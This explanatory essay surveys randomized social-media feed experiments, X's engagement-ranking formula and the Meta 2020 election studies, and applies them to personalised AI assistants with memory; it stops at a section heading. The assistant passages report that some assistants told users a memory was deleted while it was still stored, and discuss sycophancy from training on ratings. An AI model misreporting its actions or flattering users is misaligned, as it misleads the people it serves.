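# What randomized feed experiments teach about aligning personalised AI systems with user welfare

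## How feeds, feed experiments and assistants with memory work

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a service such as Facebook, Reddit or X (formerly Twitter) shows people when they open it. Software picks and orders the posts, and most large services personalise the feed, which means adapting it to each person using data about what that person did before. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can now personalise their responses too, by keeping notes on their users and drawing on them in later conversations. Since the 2010s, researchers and companies have run randomized experiments on feeds, in which they change what some people see, leave others alone and compare the two groups. Assistants have had fewer such trials, and mostly shorter ones. How much of the feed evidence applies to assistants depends a good deal on how each kind of system works.

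### How a feed scores posts

X is the best documented case, because the company has published large parts of its code, first in 2023 and several times since. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the 2025 version assembles the "For You" timeline in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the viewer follows and from accounts they don't. A machine-learning model scores the posts, and filters before and after scoring remove those that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. Finally, the software mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

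The scoring matters most here. For each candidate post, the model estimates the probability that this particular viewer will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. Such actions are engagement: things users do that a system can count. The software then multiplies each probability by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

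Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described this as the standard design on most major platforms. The score, a weighted sum, is the feed's ranking objective, the quantity it is built to maximise. A company could choose another objective, such as time spent or how satisfied people say they are. It could also use a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and needs no ranking objective or predictions.

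The probabilities and the weights are different kinds of thing. As Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out, the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's own judgment of what each reaction is worth. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0 and left the like at 0.5. Suppose a viewer's candidates include a provocative political claim and a photograph of a friend's dog, with these (invented) forecasts:

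| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political claim | 4% | 10% | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Dog photograph | 1% | 50% | 0.385 | 0.30 |

The political claim ranks first under the 2023 reply weight (13.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.59), but the dog post ranks first under the 2026 weight. The viewer's habits and the model's forecasts are the same in both cases. The order flips once the reply weight falls below about 6.7.

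Most pairs of posts have scores further apart than this. When Li and Gao used the August 2026 weights in their reconstruction of X's system to rank posts from the 2024 US election, the new ordering correlated with the old one at 0.995. So a large change to one weight can leave the overall order of a feed almost unchanged.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's code, explains that the weights multiply the forecast of what one viewer will do, not a post's running totals of likes and reports. People who divided X's August 2026 weight for a report, −234, by the 0.5 for a like wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model puts a viewer's chance of reporting a post at one in 10,000, the penalty is 0.0234, about what the post would lose if the predicted chance of a like fell by five percentage points. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have a noticeable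 effect on a post's score.

The system adjusts the score further after the sum. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, a reply from someone the viewer does not follow has its score multiplied by 0.75 for coming from a stranger and by 0.75 again for being a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original at the default settings. The weights also change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of a later release, Mick gives the weight of a like as 0.708, so any quoted weight needs a date.

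Designers also choose which actions the formula counts. In 2023, Narayanan was glad that the formula seemed to leave out how long people pause on a post, because rewarding pauses favours things people gawk at but would never endorse. The August 2026 weights include pause time, at 0.004 for each predicted second.

Outsiders can learn only so much about a feed from its code. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 release, all set to a placeholder of zero, and the model that makes the forecasts was missing. Narayanan's more fundamental objection is that a feed's effects on people depend on a loop in which users react to posts and the system learns from their reactions. Outsiders can't see this loop in the code, so they need experiments to study it.

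### Three ways to randomize a feed

The most direct way to run a feed experiment is with the platform's cooperation. X's software looks up its weights in a configuration file while it runs, and the values can differ between groups of users, so engineers can give a random sample a different feed without rewriting anything. Large platforms generally work like this. The change reaches phones as well as computers, users don't need to install anything, and the company's own logs record what they do. A company can also keep a holdout group of randomly chosen users on an older or plainer version for months or years, which is about the only way to see slow effects. Academics working with Meta used this kind of access around the 2020 US election, for example to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. However, researchers who work this way depend on the company to decide which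 changes to allow and which data to share.

Researchers who lack that access can recruit users and pay a random half of them to change a setting, such as switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one. This does not require the platform's permission, but it can only test settings the platform already offers. (In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.) Participants also know which feed they have, so their answers may partly reflect what they expect a chronological feed to do for them, and some will switch back. Deactivation experiments instead pay randomly chosen users to stop using a service for a set time. They measure the value of the whole service compared with whatever people do with the freed hours, so they provide little evidence about ranking.

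The third way is to put software between the platform and the reader. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this on Facebook, Reddit and X with a browser extension. When a participant opened a feed, the extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items and sent them to the researchers' server, which reordered them, deleted some or added others before the page appeared. This method lets researchers test rankings that no company has offered, on several platforms at once, without telling participants which version they have. It also produces an unusually full record of what people saw, which in this study came to 196 million items over six months.

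The extension had considerable drawbacks. It worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feed. It also required people to install it and keep it. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The final survey drew 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, which supports comparing the groups, but the people who stayed may still not be typical of everyone who uses these sites.

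A custom feed is a gentler version of the same approach. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders publish feeds that its users can choose to read. *PILOT* (2025), a tool for building feeds, makes each one from sources of posts, filters that include or exclude posts, and a sorting rule. Giving posts about a favourite subject a weight of +2 moves them up without removing anything else. Researchers who run a custom feed control its ranking, so they can relate what people do to exactly where each post appeared. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which recommends academic papers on Bluesky, found that a post's position strongly affects how often people like or repost it. However, the readers of such a feed chose it, and its operators learn little about what those readers do elsewhere.

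When they randomize one person at a time, all three methods miss how other people would respond to a platform-wide change. A participant's feed changes, but their friends and the people who write the posts behave as before. If a platform stopped rewarding provocation for everybody, some authors would presumably write differently, and other users would reply to different things. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects than the ones they found. They may well be right, but an experiment of this design cannot test that prediction.

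### What the experiments measure

Researchers usually measure political hostility with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one. A Democrat who rates Democrats 80 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 55. Researchers often combine the thermometer with other questions into an index. Stray and colleagues combined it with questions about social distance, meaning how comfortable people are with having members of the other party in their lives.

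Active time is the number of minutes people spend using a service, not counting time when it is just open in a tab. Companies care about it because they can sell more advertising when it is higher, but it is hard to tell from active time whether users benefit. Someone who spends ten minutes less on a site may have been bored, or may have found what they came for.

User welfare, or how well a person's life is going, is even harder to observe. Experiments approximate it with questionnaires on mood, life satisfaction or loneliness, or with stated preferences, which are what people say they want on reflection rather than what their clicks suggest. Mood can shift within an afternoon, but life satisfaction usually changes slowly, so finding no change in it after a few days is only weak evidence that the treatment has no effect on it.

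Because these scales have different units, researchers convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies across people. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.1 SD is a fifth of a point. In a bell-shaped distribution, a gain of 0.3 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. A gain of 0.03 SD, roughly the size of the average drop in polarization that Stray and colleagues report, would move them to about the 51st.

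Detecting small effects also requires very large samples, because the number of people needed grows with the square of the precision. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a trial of personalised assistants, planned for 380 people per group to detect effects of 0.30 SD. By the same arithmetic, detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 38,000 per group. Stray and colleagues needed far fewer because they pooled five altered feeds and used people's earlier answers as a baseline. An assistant trial of ordinary size could therefore miss an effect as large as the one in the feeds.

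Most of these experiments report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the assigned groups, whether or not each person complied. Suppose researchers pay 100 people to switch feeds, 60 do so, and switching narrows each one's thermometer gap by 5 points. The intention-to-treat effect is 3 points, because the average includes the 40 who didn't switch. Comparing only the 60 who switched with the control group would be less reliable, since people who follow instructions may differ from people who don't in ways that also affect their politics or mood. Dividing 3 by 0.6 gives the 5-point effect for those who switched, provided the payment affected the gap only by getting people to switch.

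### How an assistant personalises

ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, which produce text in response to the text they receive, called the context. The context normally includes a system prompt (instructions that the company places before the user's first message) and the conversation so far. The model itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so to give an assistant memory, other software stores information about the user and adds it to the context of later conversations.

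Akbulut and colleagues built two versions of this for their trial, in which 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. In one version, a model summarised the conversations at the end of each day, and the running summary went into the next day's system prompt. In the other, a model wrote a profile from a long questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand. For example, a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale became "often stays on task". A third group had an assistant that retained nothing. Commercial products mix these sources. ChatGPT has "custom instructions" that users write themselves, and some assistants can draw on data from other apps.

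Memory of this kind leaves the model unchanged. If the software omits the notes, the assistant answers as it would answer a stranger.

Training on user feedback is a separate route that changes the model itself. A company collects ratings of answers, or comparisons between two answers, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces more of what people rated highly. This usually shapes one shared model, though a company can also tune models to particular users' tastes. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kirk and colleagues in which people preferred models tuned on preference data to models that only had information about the user in the prompt. Turning memory off does not undo this training, so the user still gets a model shaped by what pleased other people.

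### Where assistants differ from feeds

A feed selects from posts that other people wrote, whereas an assistant writes its own content. Researchers studying a feed can list the candidate posts and see which ones the ranking pushed down. An assistant has no such list, and an experimenter who wants to change what people read has to change the model, its instructions or its memory. The two kinds of system are becoming somewhat more alike. For example, X's code can attach labels from Grok, the company's own language model, to every post it ranks.

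An assistant also converses with people, who tell it things directly, including things they would never post. It can respond to a stated worry within seconds, whereas a feed has to infer the worry from clicks.

People usually ask an assistant for help with something, from rewording an email to deciding whether to leave a partner, and its answer may shape what they do next. Engagement is therefore an even poorer guide to user welfare than it is for a feed, because a visit may last longer when the assistant keeps getting the answer wrong than when it solves the problem at once.

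People who have studied feeds draw different lessons from them. Some think engagement objectives fail users, others think ranking has little effect, and others would let users choose for themselves. These views are not strictly incompatible, but they suggest different designs for an assistant.

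## The case that optimising for engagement fails users

Critics of engagement ranking often blame advertising, since a company that sells attention has a reason to keep people scrolling. A more troubling criticism applies even without that motive. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, and show that it can still make them worse off because it infers what they want from what they do. They compare it to a well-meaning party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

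### A user with two minds

The host assumes that people's choices show what they value, which economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg and colleagues drop this assumption and split the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so "utility" here means benefit as system 2 would judge it.

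The user sees a stream of items, one after another. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

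A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains v̄ − W per item on average, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to system 2, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average and costs W each time. Adding the phases together gives:

utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

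session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If a visit would have negative utility, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away. The platform can measure session length but not utility directly. When p is zero and only q changes, session length and utility rise together, and revealed preference works well. Raising p, however, lengthens the session while lowering utility, so the platform can't tell from longer sessions alone whether utility has risen or fallen.

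In practice, gripping content is often more enjoyable too, and Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this. Suppose W is 1, q is 0.75 and the average value of an item is 1.2 + p, so that content gets better as it gets more moreish. (The numbers are invented, but the formulas are theirs.)

| Moreishness (p) | Average value (v̄) | Items viewed per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
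| 0.5 | 1.7 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.95 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The best feed for the user has p at 0.5 and keeps them for five items. The feed that maximises engagement has p at 0.8 and keeps them for eight items, but leaves them no better off than if they had never opened the app. If a platform moved from the first feed to the second in small steps, every test would show engagement rising. If it went slightly further, the user would quit, because a visit at p = 0.9 would leave them worse off by 4.6. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users of a service suddenly delete their accounts.

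They also prove, more generally, that whenever the most engaging feed differs from the best one for the user, it is either more moreish, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case involves no impulsiveness. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Suppose a concise series has a value of 3 per item and a q of 0.5, so that the user watches two items and gains 4. If the series is padded, with a value of 1.5 per item and a q of 0.8, the user watches five items but gains only 2.5. This second case probably carries over most directly to assistants.

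Engagement can also be a good guide, so the case against engagement ranking depends on what real feeds contain. If p never exceeds a small number α, and every item's value lies within β of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement reduces the user's utility by at most 2β times the length of the best session, plus α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α). With α at 0.05, β at 0.1, v₀ at 2 and a best session of five items, the loss is at most about 1.1, out of a utility of roughly 5. Kleinberg and colleagues liken such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

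### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Researchers can't observe p or v̄ in a real feed, but they can ask people whether they want the posts that the ranking picks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking chose for each person, covering the page so that the person couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made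 them feel about each side.

Compared with the chronological tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility toward the author's political opponents (0.24 SD). In an earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, 62% of the ranked political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 38%. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, independently found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

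After reading ranked political tweets, people felt worse about the other party (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test for whatever brings people back. Ranked tweets made readers a little happier (0.12 SD), but they raised anger by more than twice as much (0.27 SD) and also increased sadness and anxiety.

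The results on what people wanted were mixed. Participants preferred the ranked tweets overall, but only by 0.06 SD, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline makes people spend more time on the service, so the extra time seems to have given users very little more of what they said they valued, and in politics it seems to have given them less. Kleinberg and colleagues warn about this pattern, though only the political tweets show it clearly.

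Participants in this study answered survey questions about some 20 tweets rather than using one feed or the other over time, and any irritation they felt at a tweet may have faded within hours. They were also younger and more Democratic (56% against 43%) than Twitter users in a national election survey.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a possible remedy, a timeline of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the same set. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked timeline, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new timeline also had fewer tweets from political opponents, whereas Twitter's ranking had shown people more of them than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets against 11%). Giving people what they asked for therefore made their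 feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, most of this side effect went away. They caution that they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform could search a larger set of posts for civil ones from the other side.

### The 2026 audit of X

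In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach X's ranked "For You" feed. They asked 715 US users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and collected their feeds with a browser extension. They then used a language model to label the values each post expressed. The data come from September and October 2024. Gault reported on the study in August 2026 in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

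People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. Their own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that the ranking amplified. Among posts from accounts people had chosen, the ranking therefore tended to pick those that matched their values less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive.

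Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies showed almost no such match, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). People often reply to argue. X's 2023 formula weighted replies far above likes, so a system learning from those arguments would show people more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. The engagement data that could be matched to values covered 961 actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein told Gault that the study was observational, and that Democrats might see more unwelcome posts because X carries more right-wing content or because they are more likely to respond to provocation.

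In both audits, engagement ranking picked posts at odds with what people say about themselves. The audits differ on how far this goes, as Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. This may be because the audits measured different things. For example, someone who cares deeply about tolerance may still want to see an intolerant speech by a politician they oppose.

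X may also have changed since. *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company cut such content by an order of magnitude after the study came out. The lower reply weight that X published that month would probably not be enough to cause that cut, because it left the order of election posts almost unchanged in Li and Gao's reconstruction, but X could have made other changes.

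### Assistants that "know you"

Miranda Bogen worked on AI policy at Meta and then ran the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, she argues that assistants with memory are on course to repeat the harms of feeds. Companies promoted personalised feeds and advertisements as more relevant and helpful, but she thinks they led to widespread manipulation and discrimination. AI companies now make the same promise about assistants that "know you", and they hold far more intimate information. People may use one assistant to draft work emails, interpret a blood test and plan a budget, and what they say during one task can affect the answers they get in another.

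Bogen's case rests mainly on incentives, the most familiar of which is advertising. *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI were all exploring advertising in their chatbots. Meta's privacy policy already allows it to use conversations with its assistant to personalise content and advertisements across its services, although the company says it excludes topics such as health and religion from ad targeting. Bogen thinks the pressure would exist even without advertising. Language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company has reason to use memory to make it harder for users to leave. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this lowers W, the value of the alternative. A user who would have to explain their life again to a rival assistant may stay with one that serves them worse.

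*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) describes "user modelling", in which software condenses a person's behaviour into a string of numbers for the assistant to use. Recommendation and advertising systems use similar profiles. It can be hard even for developers to tell which traits such a profile has captured, let alone for users to correct it. Bogen adds that companies and outside testers usually evaluate a model on its own, so they can miss harms that arise only when the model is combined with a particular person's history. Her team also found that assistants sometimes told users they had deleted a memory that was still stored, though a reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT could not.

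Bogen gives good reasons to expect trouble, but she offers no measurement of it. Her essay does not establish that any company trains its assistant to maximise time or return visits, or that memory has made users worse off. Memory is also harder to judge than autoplay, because the same stored facts that make it costly to leave can make the answers better. A company that sees people with memory coming back more often faces the host's problem again. (Training on users' ratings brings the further risk of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or their interests.)

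### Why people who stay might be satisfied

Defenders of current practice can reply that platforms stopped relying on clicks alone some time ago. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms rank posts partly by predicting how users would answer survey questions about them. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. If so, a company that plans for the long term has a selfish reason to satisfy people's reflective preferences. Besbes (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model. In the model, optimising for engagement signals can greatly reduce users' utility, but a sufficiently patient platform can come close to maximising both engagement and utility by showing a mix of popular and niche items and learning who likes what.

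Perhaps people who keep using an app are getting what they value. They are adults who could delete it, and a survey answer doesn't commit them to anything. Someone who says they want in-depth foreign reporting but watches cooking videos every evening may just like cooking videos.

This is a serious objection, but retention is weaker evidence than it looks. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, everyone who opens the app expects to gain at least as much as they would elsewhere, including the user at p = 0.8, who gains nothing extra. So if people forecast their own behaviour accurately, their return rules out only feeds that leave them worse off than their alternatives. Surveys add information, but Milli and colleagues point out that platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, and that engagement still dominates ranking decisions.

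A company can learn more from how many people visit its feed than from how long they stay. Suppose people differ in how good their alternatives are. As the feed becomes more moreish, those with better things to do stop coming, while the rest stay longer. Average session length rises, which looks like success, but a company that also counts its visitors can see the problem. The objection is therefore strongest for companies that track whether people return over months and act on what they learn.

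### What the model leaves open

Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p, q or v̄ for any real service, but they suggest some ways to learn about them, such as prompting users to take a break. A break gives people who are merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on, so a sharp drop in use would suggest moreish content. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment with a bedtime reminder, shows how this test could mislead. The reminder was meant to curb late-night use, but it also led people to respond to kinds of content the system had rarely shown them. The system appears to have learned from those responses, and engagement was higher after the campaign ended. The 2022 model cannot capture this because its content does not adapt during use and its users do not form habits.

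The model also treats each person's preferences as fixed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents a later model in the same family, in which a person's intention can differ from one session to the next. This seems closer to how people use an assistant, sometimes for a quick fact and sometimes for a long conversation, and it makes a single target for session length seem even less sensible.

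It is harder to say whether a platform should always follow users' system 2 preferences. Milli and colleagues found that, on reflection, people wanted fewer posts from their political opponents, and suggest that this preference may be deliberate rather than impulsive. A platform that followed such preferences perfectly might therefore suit each user but leave them knowing less about the other side. The model includes only the user's own benefit, so it can't account for that drawback.

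## The case that feed ranking changes little

The hostility toward the other party that Milli and colleagues measured on Twitter was a reaction to about 20 tweets and may not have lasted. The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study is the largest attempt to find out whether months of a different feed change people's politics. Academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to alter feeds around that year's presidential election. Participants in five trials saw noticeably different content, but the researchers detected no change in political attitudes in any trial.

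Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the numbers for Facebook: 14.6 million people saw an invitation, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part. The researchers assigned participants at random to an ordinary feed or an altered one, and surveyed them before and after the election. (Other arms of the project paid people to deactivate their accounts.)

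### Five altered feeds

| Change to the feed | Length | Effect on what people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Three months | On Facebook, uncivil content fell by almost half, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds |
| No reshared posts | Three months | Political news fell, as did content from untrustworthy sources |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Three months | Such posts fell by about a third |
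| No political advertisements | Six weeks | Political advertisements fell to zero, from an average of 23 a week on Facebook and 6 on Instagram |
| Fewer posts from untrustworthy sources | Several months | Such posts fell by about 70% |

In the first trial, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed, a remedy many critics of ranking had proposed, and left the others with Meta's usual ranking. Columbia Journalism Review put the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. On Facebook, the share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. These sources were friends, groups and pages whose politics Meta's software predicted to match the user's. The share from sources on the other side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, while the share from moderate or mixed sources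 rose.

In an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Andrew Guess, a Princeton researcher who helped lead the trial, said that the share of political news also rose in the chronological feed. This suggests that Meta's ranking had been limiting political content for the average user. Initially, political news made up only about 6% of the feed, and content from untrustworthy sources less than 3%. After three months, the two groups did not differ detectably in affective polarization, how closely their opinions followed party lines, knowledge of the election or turnout.

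Guess and colleagues ran a second trial on Facebook, which removed reshared posts. Resharing is how posts go viral, so the researchers expected its removal to reduce exposure to inflammatory material and polarization. The share of the feed that came from friends fell by 10 percentage points, and posts from groups and pages replaced it. Polarization did not change detectably, and neither did trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election or support for political violence. The one exception was that participants without reshares knew less about recent news, though this drop was no longer clear once the researchers weighted the participants to resemble Facebook's users as a whole. Guess attributes the drop to the fact that most political news on Facebook arrives as reshares, and more of it comes from reliable sources than from unreliable ones.

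Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the "echo chamber" idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. In a trial with 23,377 Facebook users, they ranked all content from like-minded friends, groups and pages lower in the feeds of randomly chosen participants for three months. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes they had named in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. However, the treatment was milder than it sounds. The median Facebook user got just over half of their content from like-minded sources, but less than 7% of what people saw was political news, and like-minded sources can include relatives who post holiday photographs. Most of the freed space went to sources in neither camp, so participants did not see much more from their opponents.

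Advertisements are separate from the ranking of posts, but removing them tests whether paid political messages in a feed have much effect. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, replacing every political advertisement with a non-political one for some of them in the six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates.

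This trial sets the clearest limit on the size of any effect. Its 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) exclude effects above 0.043 standard deviations (SD) for affective polarization, knowledge and several other outcomes. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the upper limit equals about two years of that growth.

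Another group on Facebook lost only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. This comes closer to a test of personalisation, and it also had no effect that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The content of the advertisements may explain much of this. People mostly saw advertisements from the party they already supported, and of the advertisements for the presidential race, 46% were for fundraising and only 26% were for persuasion.

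The most recently published trial, from July 2026, is also the most direct test of worries about misinformation. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues cut consenting users' exposure to sources that repeatedly publish falsehoods by about 70%. They found no measurable effects, even among participants who had been seeing a lot of this material. Most people see little of it anyway, so finding no change in the average user's beliefs would not be surprising on its own.

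### Where the time went

People with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Iyer gives the drop as 73%, but this looks like a slip. In the reshare trial, which has the same control-group figures for like-minded content, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, so the participants were unusually heavy users. The group without reshares spent 64% more time than the average US user, or about 5% less than the control group.

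Instagram users who got the chronological feed shifted some of their time to other apps. Over the study period, their use of TikTok rose by 36% (2.19 hours) and their use of YouTube by 20% (5.63 hours), a combined increase of about five minutes a day. Participants whose feeds had no reshares did not measurably increase their use of other apps, perhaps because the change freed up so little of their time.

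Because of this displacement, a company that gives up ranking by itself will probably lose some of its users' time to rivals that keep it. The displacement also makes the trial harder to interpret. TikTok and YouTube rank what they show, so some participants replaced part of one ranked feed with more of another. The Instagram trial therefore measured the effect of a chronological Instagram feed when ranked video was still available elsewhere, not the effect of doing without ranking.

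Grossmann asked Guess whether the fall in use meant that people like ranked feeds and are wrong about what they want. Guess replied that what people do may differ from what they would say they prefer, and that other changes to ranking might improve a feed without reducing engagement as much. The trials show that Meta's ranking is good at keeping people on the platform but, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows, this is little evidence about whether they are glad of the extra time.

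### Meta's emergency changes

The trial compared a chronological feed with Facebook's usual ranked feed, but Meta changed the ranking partway through. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes during the experiment to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021.

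Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This is the same gap as the two-thirds rise in the table, but measured relative to the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of it may have come from the emergency changes. If so, the gap overstates how much Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

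Suppose the changes caused the whole 24% fall and had no effect on the chronological feed. Without them, the gap between the feeds would have been about 22% instead of 40.9% if they had applied throughout the trial, or about 32% if they had applied only from election day, which covers a little over half of the trial. In either case, the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content, but its advantage would have been a good deal smaller. These estimates are rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and Meta has not disclosed the timing or effects of most of the changes, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation properly.

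The authors respond that their paper had already acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system as the comparison. That caveat is fair for any trial of this kind, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking system had changed during the trial. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a related dispute with two of the project's researchers, makes the wider complaint that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

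The critique does less damage to the findings about attitudes. It implies that the trial compared a chronological feed with Facebook's emergency ranking, so any harm from the ranking may have been smaller than usual. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed far more untrustworthy content than the emergency measures seem to have done, and still found no measurable change in beliefs. The missing 24% is therefore unlikely to explain why attitudes did not change. The emergency measures could also have altered other things in the feed, but there is little evidence either way.

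Meta's role raises a question of trust. Allcott and colleagues state that the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who evaluated the collaboration as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), a misinformation researcher warns that platforms may use the latest trial to exonerate themselves. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues conclude only that reducing exposure is unlikely to have *immediate* effects on attitudes and beliefs.

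### What the null results rule out

There are several ways that a particular change to ranking could have no detectable effect even if ranking does have an effect.

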